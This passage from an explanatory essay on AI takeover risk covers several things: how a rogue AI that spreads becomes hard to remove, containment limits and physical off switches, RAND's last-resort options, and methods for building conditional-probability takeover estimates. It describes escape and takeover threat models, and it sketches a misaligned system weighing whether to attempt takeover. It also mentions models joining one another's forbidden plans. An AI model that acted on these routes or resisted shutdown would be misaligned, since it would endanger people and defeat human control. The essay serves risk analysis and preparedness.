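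Delay matters because a spreading system becomes harder to remove completely. Suppose it starts at one site and the number of sites doubles every week. After one week there are two sites to close, and after ten weeks, roughly as long as OpenAI took, there are 1,024. If officials have an independent 95 per cent chance of closing each site, they have a 90 per cent chance of closing both sites after one week, but practically no chance of closing all 1,024 after ten. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance at each site, they would have only about a 36 per cent chance of closing all 1,024.

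The doubling rate is invented, and the leading models might spread much more slowly, because they need powerful chips that few buildings contain. But many more sites could run an escaped copy than could have trained the original. A few surviving copies would be much weaker than a system running on whole data centres. Officials who can't remove every copy may still be able to keep the system too small to take over, if they can take computers away from it at least as fast as it gains them.

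A system can also become hard to switch off without moving, if hospitals, banks and the army depend on it and a shutdown would hurt the people it is meant to protect. The responders may depend on the system too. Some of Smith and colleagues' players argued that only AI could defend against AI-enabled attacks, and wanted plans to keep developing AI during the crisis. Those plans would help little if the best defensive AI was the system that had gone rogue.

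### What people could prepare beforehand

It is easiest to limit a system's reach before anyone suspects it. Stix and colleagues recommend restricting three things: where an organisation uses an AI system, what tools and access the system has there, and what it may do with them without asking. An AI that plans maintenance at a power station, for example, needs to read the equipment records but not to operate the switches. These limits work even if nobody knows the system's goals.

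But Stix and colleagues expect competition to weaken the limits, because an AI with more access is more useful. Society would then reach what they call a state of vulnerability, in which a system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. From then on, they write, "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and they think people would be highly unlikely to avoid a loss of control forever.

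Their argument doesn't show how soon a loss of control would happen. The chance of at least one in a century is 63 per cent if the annual risk is 1 per cent, but only about 1 per cent if the annual risk is 0.01 per cent. Preparation can matter a great deal at the higher risk, and rehearsing it makes it more useful in either case.

Stix and colleagues ask for emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Somani and colleagues add that developers should practise theirs regularly. For a data centre, a plan would have to specify who can shut the building down, how they would prove the order was genuine, and how to turn off the backup power. The players in RAND's exercise also wanted manual controls and physical off switches in robots and other networked machines, since an intruder could disable a switch that exists only in software. Some players worried about security and civil rights if the government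 could switch off so many privately owned products.

### Last resorts against a system that has spread

If containment fails, the remaining options are much worse. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examines three that the United States might be able to use quickly, alone and with global effect. He assumes that the AI has spread worldwide, or soon will, and threatens the government's survival and the general welfare.

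**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. But the strongest effects would reach only about 100,000 square kilometres under each explosion. Exposing a tenth of the world's land (about 15 million square kilometres) to these effects would take roughly 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment they would destroy, and ordinary buildings provide some shielding. A windowless metal building, similar to many data centres, weakens the pulse about tenfold.

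The pulse could do enormous harm by crippling the power and communications people need to survive and to keep fighting the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or stored backups, the attack might leave it stronger relative to humans. Other nuclear states would also see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might respond with one. Vermeer thinks local measures, such as cutting power to a region, would be better wherever people can identify the targets.

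Governments could try to **shut down the internet** to stop the AI from copying itself to new places and to prevent its copies from working together. They could try to disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or disconnect cables and exchange points. The United States would have the most influence over the directory, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But disabling the directory would hinder people much more than the AI, which could use the numerical addresses instead.

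Traffic between networks depends on large companies in many countries, and the United States could not command them all at once. Physically disconnecting the networks would be even harder, because the world has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Closing the busiest exchanges would slow the AI's communications and might isolate some regions, but it would also disrupt banking, emergency services and military operations. Every existing copy of the AI would keep running, and the people trying to remove those copies could no longer coordinate online.

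**Sending AI against AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds of program that governments might release. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue system. In principle, both could follow the rogue AI wherever it had spread, with less harm to people than the other options. Defenders could also run the hunter/killer AI in whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on stolen computers.

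Vermeer considers using another AI to hunt the rogue system relatively more likely to work, but also the most speculative approach. The hunter may be too slow to win if it has to wait for human approval, and it may also get out of control if allowed to act freely. If the rogue system is far ahead of every other AI, nobody has a hunter good enough to catch it.

Vermeer suggests using the options in layers, with AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and the electromagnetic pulse only if everything else fails. However, the layers could interfere with each other. The AI tools need network connections to reach their targets, so shutting down the internet would cut them off too, and a pulse would destroy the defenders' own computers. He doubts that even all three together would be enough. He concludes that countries should plan together beforehand, which would allow many local responses instead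 of a single global one, and that prevention matters most.

### Recovering

Removing the AI would not by itself restore the power, payments and food deliveries that had stopped during the attack. The RAND players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. Some also wanted a separate way to communicate, because they expected the AI to have compromised the telephone network. The players disagreed about whether to ask the public for help. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

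Backups have to be older than the intrusion, or people may reinstall the AI along with everything else. If the AI had been hiding for months, that could mean losing the records from those months. People would also need a way to check that a repaired network was clean without relying on AI tools the attacker might have altered.

Resilience is useful long before a takeover attempt. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI accidents may become a normal part of life, and that countries which cope well with them could overtake countries that got advanced AI first. He is concerned with ordinary and severe disruptions rather than a hostile superintelligence, but some of the same preparations would help against both. If hospitals can work for two weeks without AI, officials can order a shutdown on weaker evidence, because fewer people would die if the alarm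 were false.

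## Combining the answers into one estimate

Preparation makes it more likely that somebody stops a takeover attempt, but that is only one of the four questions. To see how much any one answer matters, an analyst has to turn all four into a single probability. The conditions have to be precise enough for people to agree later on whether they held. Somebody is nearly always ahead, for instance, so the first condition below sets a minimum lead. In this example, all four have to hold at some time before 2040:

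1. One developer is at least three months ahead of every rival when its system becomes better than people at AI research.
2. The gap grows until no rival system is a match for the leader's.
3. The leader's system could turn that gap into physical power, in spite of other countries' nuclear weapons.
4. Rival systems and governments would fail to stop it in time.

The probability that a single system could win is then

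P(1) × P(2 if 1 holds) × P(3 if 1 and 2 hold) × P(4 if 1, 2 and 3 hold).

If each of these is 50 per cent, the result is about 6 per cent. With the first at 50 per cent and each later one at 80 per cent if the earlier ones hold, it is about 26 per cent. These numbers are illustrations, as are those in the worked examples that follow.

### Why one answer changes the others

A larger gap makes every later step easier because the leader's system can design better weapons, prepare an attack faster and hide more from rivals. The third and fourth conditions are therefore more likely if the second holds.

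Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that AI research speeds itself up explosively. If it does, each of the last three conditions has a 95 per cent chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 35 per cent chance. Averaged over both cases, each condition has a 50 per cent chance. Multiplying the three averages gives 12.5 per cent, but the chance that all three hold is really

0.25 × 0.95³ + 0.75 × 0.35³ ≈ 0.25,

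which is twice as much. Going step by step gives the same answer if the analyst updates along the way. Once the lead has grown, the chance that an explosion is under way rises from 25 to 48 per cent, which puts the third condition at 64 per cent. If that holds too, the fourth is at 78 per cent.

An enormous lead can also work against the leader, because rivals who can see it have more reason to attack while they still can.

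### Multiplying until nothing seems possible

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave each a 50 per cent chance. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25 per cent chance, but the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied 74 per cent.

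In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this case to explain how people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into stages. They tend to revise their beliefs too little when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding, overlook other ways to reach the outcome, and avoid very high probabilities. The market's 74 per cent implied something like 90 and 80 per cent for Trump's last two stages, which would have sounded overconfident at the time. Someone who never gives any stage more than 80 per cent will put any ten-stage outcome at 11 per cent or less. Yudkowsky advises against using the method at all. *Multiple stages of fallacy*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, likewise claims that it gives systematically low answers, even when people multiply conditional probabilities.

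One of Yudkowsky's targets was Jeff Kaufman, who had used about 30 probabilities to estimate whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them) would work. Kaufman replied that his figures were already conditional, and that he had considered only one route because he thought it far more likely than the others. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before calling it a fallacy. That is reasonable, since one bad election forecast doesn't discredit the method. But a commenter showed how hard it is to condition properly. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 per cent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, and most of the later steps would then be more likely too.

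Joe Carlsmith, who has published a multi-step estimate himself, answers that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to be true. Some outcomes do require many conditions, so Steckler's argument isn't wrong just because it multiplies probabilities across a long series of obstacles. The remedy is to use few steps, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones happened, and then check whether grouping the steps differently changes the answer.

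### Trusting a story too much

The Sable story can cause the opposite error. Each event follows from the one before, so a reader who can't find a fault may conclude that a takeover is almost certain. But every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as told. For example, a takeover that begins with a pandemic cannot be more likely than a takeover by any means. A good story can show that a route isn't obviously blocked, but someone still has to estimate how likely each step is.

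A useful way to judge the third and fourth conditions is to take a particular obstacle, such as the way sound fades in seawater, and ask what the system would have to invent and build to get past it, and how long that would take. Some people skip this work by saying that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle, which sets both conditions to 100 per cent without examining them. That may be true of some conceivable system, but the purpose of the estimate is to judge whether it is true of one that has only just passed a threshold.

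### Adding up the routes

The four conditions describe only one route to takeover. A system with a one-month lead fails the first condition, but it could still take over if its lead grew later. An analyst therefore has to multiply the probabilities of the steps within each route and then combine the results across routes.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a quick attack with an engineered disease would work, an 8 per cent chance for waiting until robots are common, and a 5 per cent chance for gaining control of a government that relies on the system. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one would work is

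1 − 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21.

Adding the probabilities of the three routes gives 23 per cent, which is correct only if no two of them could work in the same world. If they all depend on the same thing, such as a one-year lead, the two less likely routes may work only where the most likely one does. In that case, the total is 10 per cent.

Long lists of routes can also mislead. Ten independent routes at 5 per cent each give a combined probability of about 40 per cent, and anyone reluctant to assign a route less than 5 per cent can raise the total by thinking of more routes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of this error.

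In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related complaint about Carlsmith's estimate. He argues that Carlsmith considers how people might avoid a catastrophe, when he should consider how they might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching that state may take many steps too. An analyst can check for this bias by also estimating the chance of a safe outcome step by step. If the two estimates total much less than 100 per cent, at least one is too low or leaves out some routes.

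### From ability to an actual takeover

So far the estimate covers only whether a system could win. The chance that a misaligned system actually takes over is

P(it could win) × P(it is misaligned, if it could win) × P(it tries, if both are true).

Multiplying 26 per cent for the first, 30 per cent for the second and 50 per cent for the third gives about 4 per cent. The first number already includes the chance of success, because under the fourth condition, nobody stops the system, so multiplying by that chance again would count the same doubt twice.

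Whether a misaligned system tries to take over depends partly on how likely it thinks it is to succeed. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, continuing to work for people at 60 and a failed attempt at 0. It then gains by trying only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60 per cent. People could also order an obedient system to take over for them. That risk needs a separate estimate, which is then added to get the total.

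### What the published estimates measure

Most published figures don't measure whether a single system could take over the world. Kokotajlo's 30 per cent comes closest, although it also includes projects run by people. He later withdrew a central step in the argument behind it.

The best-known multi-step estimate is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in 2021). He multiplied the conditional probabilities of six premises and got about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe (a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's prospects) by 2070. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports how superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, judged the same premises in May 2023.

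| Premise, if the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
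| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The totals don't show that the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises but much less worried that AI could go on to defeat humanity. The fifth premise is closest to the questions about physical power and resistance, but it covers the combined effect of many systems, so it includes coordinated takeovers.

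Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers gives 0.2 per cent, a fifth of their direct estimate. This gap is some evidence for Yudkowsky's warning, although a product of medians may not match the product of any one forecaster's answers. Carlsmith's own total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent when he used low and high guesses for each premise, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

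Survey results depend heavily on who answers. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these results with those from the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, whose mean answer to nearly the same question was 50.5 per cent before the event began. These people had chosen to attend, so they were not a typical group.

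*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives a median estimate of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 respondents, surveyed in February 2026 at a summit on existential risk, were also a selected group. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

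The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a narrower outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. In May and June, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. This outcome excludes a takeover that kills few people and can include disasters in which no AI seeks power.

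Individual experts have given higher figures for shorter periods. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In a comment on the February survey, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent. He mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25 per cent of the time. Together these imply about a 9 per cent chance that AI takes over within ten years and extinction follows, though Greenblatt's estimate allows up to 300 years for the extinction. None of these figures is limited to cases where a single system wins alone.

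Such numbers are personal judgements, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that they have no data behind them and only sound scientific. But vague words are worse. For example, Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. One reader could take that to mean 2 per cent and another 40 per cent.

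### Observations that should change the estimate

| Question | Should raise the estimate | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Is one developer ahead? | Outside evaluators find one company's unreleased system more than six months ahead of all others | They find the best unreleased systems about level |
| Does the lead grow? | The leader's research speeds up much more than its rivals' | Rivals reproduce new abilities faster than before |
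| Can the system gain physical power? | One developer's models come to control most robots, or weapons that need no crew | Armies and factories keep manual controls and regularly test them |
| Do others fail to stop it? | In experiments, models from rival companies join one another's forbidden plans | Models report such plans, or a government shows in a drill that it can halt a company's training within days |

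An observation should move the estimate according to how much more likely that observation is if the condition holds than if it doesn't. In the earlier example, the chance of an explosive speed-up was 25 per cent. If a new measurement is three times as likely if the speed-up is coming than if it isn't, the chance of the speed-up rises to 50 per cent, and the chance that the last three conditions all hold rises from 25 to 45 per cent. Evidence about the growth of the lead therefore also changes the answers about physical power and resistance.

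For the last question, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition by AI company employees, gives a starting point: it says the world still lacks the tools to deliberately slow progress across all the leading companies. If such a tool were developed and tested, that would be a good reason to lower the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would be a much weaker reason to lower the estimate, because it would not limit companies' internal use.
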